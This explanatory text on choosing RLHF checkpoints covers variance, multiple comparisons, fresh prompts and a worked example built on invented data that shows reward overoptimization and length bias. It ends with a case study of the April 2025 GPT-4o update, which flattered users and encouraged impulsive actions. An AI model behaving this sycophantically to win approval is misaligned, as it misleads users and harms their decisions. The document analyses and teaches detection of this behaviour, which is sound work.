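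Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the noise in a model's score. Miller calculates that if the prompts are evenly spread in difficulty, two answers per prompt cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good substitute, because it changes the policy under test.

Testing every pair of checkpoints increases the chance of finding a false winner. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests found a significant difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, which gives even more chances for a false positive. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, then comparing pairs with a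 correction for the number of tests.

When the top checkpoints are statistically tied, the developer still has to choose one, and it makes sense to do so on other grounds, such as shorter answers or a smaller KL divergence.

### Why the final prompts must be new

Let $J$ be the checkpoint that the developer selects, $W(J)$ its true win rate, and $\widehat{W}_{\text{new}}(J)$ its measured win rate on new prompts from the same distribution. Then

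$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{W}_{\text{new}}(J)\,\big|\,\text{selection results}\big]=W(J)$$

The selection results determine which checkpoint is $J$, but they do not affect whether the new prompts happen to suit it. Luck is as likely to raise the new score as to lower it, so the new score has no selection bias. If the developer dislikes the result and uses it to choose another checkpoint, scores on these prompts are no longer free of that bias.

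New prompts remove the selection bias, but the estimates are still noisy. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items gave the right gain on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. New prompts also don't correct for a biased judge, so people should make the final comparison. They need to judge only one or two checkpoints at this stage.

A developer can safely reuse old scores for one purpose, which is to test whether further training has improved the selected checkpoint. Because the checkpoint was selected for its high score, that score is probably inflated by luck. This makes the improvement look smaller, so reuse tends to hide real gains rather than create false ones. Chen and Li prove that McNemar's test stays within its nominal false-positive rate in this situation, provided that the scores are binary and the developer chose the further training recipe without using the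 selection prompts. Reuse also saves work because only the new version has to answer those prompts.

### A worked example

This table shows invented data for five checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run. Accuracy is the frozen reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs of each checkpoint's own answers. A separate judge measured each checkpoint's win rate against the starting policy on 805 prompts.

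| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Proxy reward | Win rate | Average length (words) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **72%** | 0.4 | 55.0% | 210 | 3 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.9 | 61.0% | 220 | 7 |
| 3 | 66% | 1.3 | 64.0% | 235 | 12 |
| 4 | 58% | 1.7 | **65.5%** | 340 | 21 |
| 5 | 51% | **2.0** | 60.0% | 430 | 35 |

Accuracy is highest at checkpoint 1, win rate at checkpoint 4, and proxy reward at checkpoint 5. Accuracy on fresh pairs mainly indicates whether further training is likely to help, so 72% at checkpoint 1 is a reason to continue training. From checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, proxy reward rises but win rate falls, and the reward model's accuracy is close to chance at checkpoint 5, which suggests overoptimization.

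Checkpoint 2's win rate is three points below checkpoint 3's, a difference of less than two standard errors, so the two could be equally good. But the reward model was still 70% accurate at checkpoint 2, so the improvement from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3 is probably real.

The difficult choice is between checkpoints 3 and 4. Checkpoint 4 has 12 more wins. Suppose the two had different results on 190 prompts, of which checkpoint 4 won 101 and checkpoint 3 won 89. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur more than 40% of the time. Checkpoint 4's answers are also 45% longer, and judges often favour longer answers. Suppose controlling for length changes the win rates to 62% for checkpoint 3 and 57% for checkpoint 4.

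The correction could be wrong if the extra detail is useful, so the developer provisionally chooses checkpoint 3 and asks people to compare it directly with checkpoint 4 on 400 new prompts. They prefer checkpoint 3 on 224 of them, or 56%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 61%, so the developer keeps it. If people had preferred checkpoint 4 by the same margin, the longer answers would presumably have been better, and the developer should have switched.

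### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the launch:

| Check | Result |
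|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI decided to launch because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the expert testers.

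Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI did not publish the figures, but nothing in its account suggests that the users in the trial were unrepresentative or that a larger trial would have produced a different result. More users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

The training and the evaluation partly overlapped. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI's user trials also look at those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore do well in both. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

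Stricter separation might not have been enough, because people who had never rated a ChatGPT answer might also have enjoyed the flattery. The update could well have passed all four steps of the procedure above.

A preference records which answer someone likes at the time, but the effects of advice come later. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Suppose that in 5% of conversations the user wants support for a bad decision, and that 70% of those users prefer the model that agrees. If users are evenly split in all other conversations, the agreeable model has a win rate of 51%. Its entire lead comes from the harmful answers, so even a perfectly measured win rate would show them as an improvement.

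Developers therefore need some checks that can block a release however high the win rate is. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. One simple sycophancy test is to ask each question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and count how often the model's answer changes to match the user's opinion. Such a test catches only problems the developer has already thought of. To find others, OpenAI planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to release models to volunteers first.
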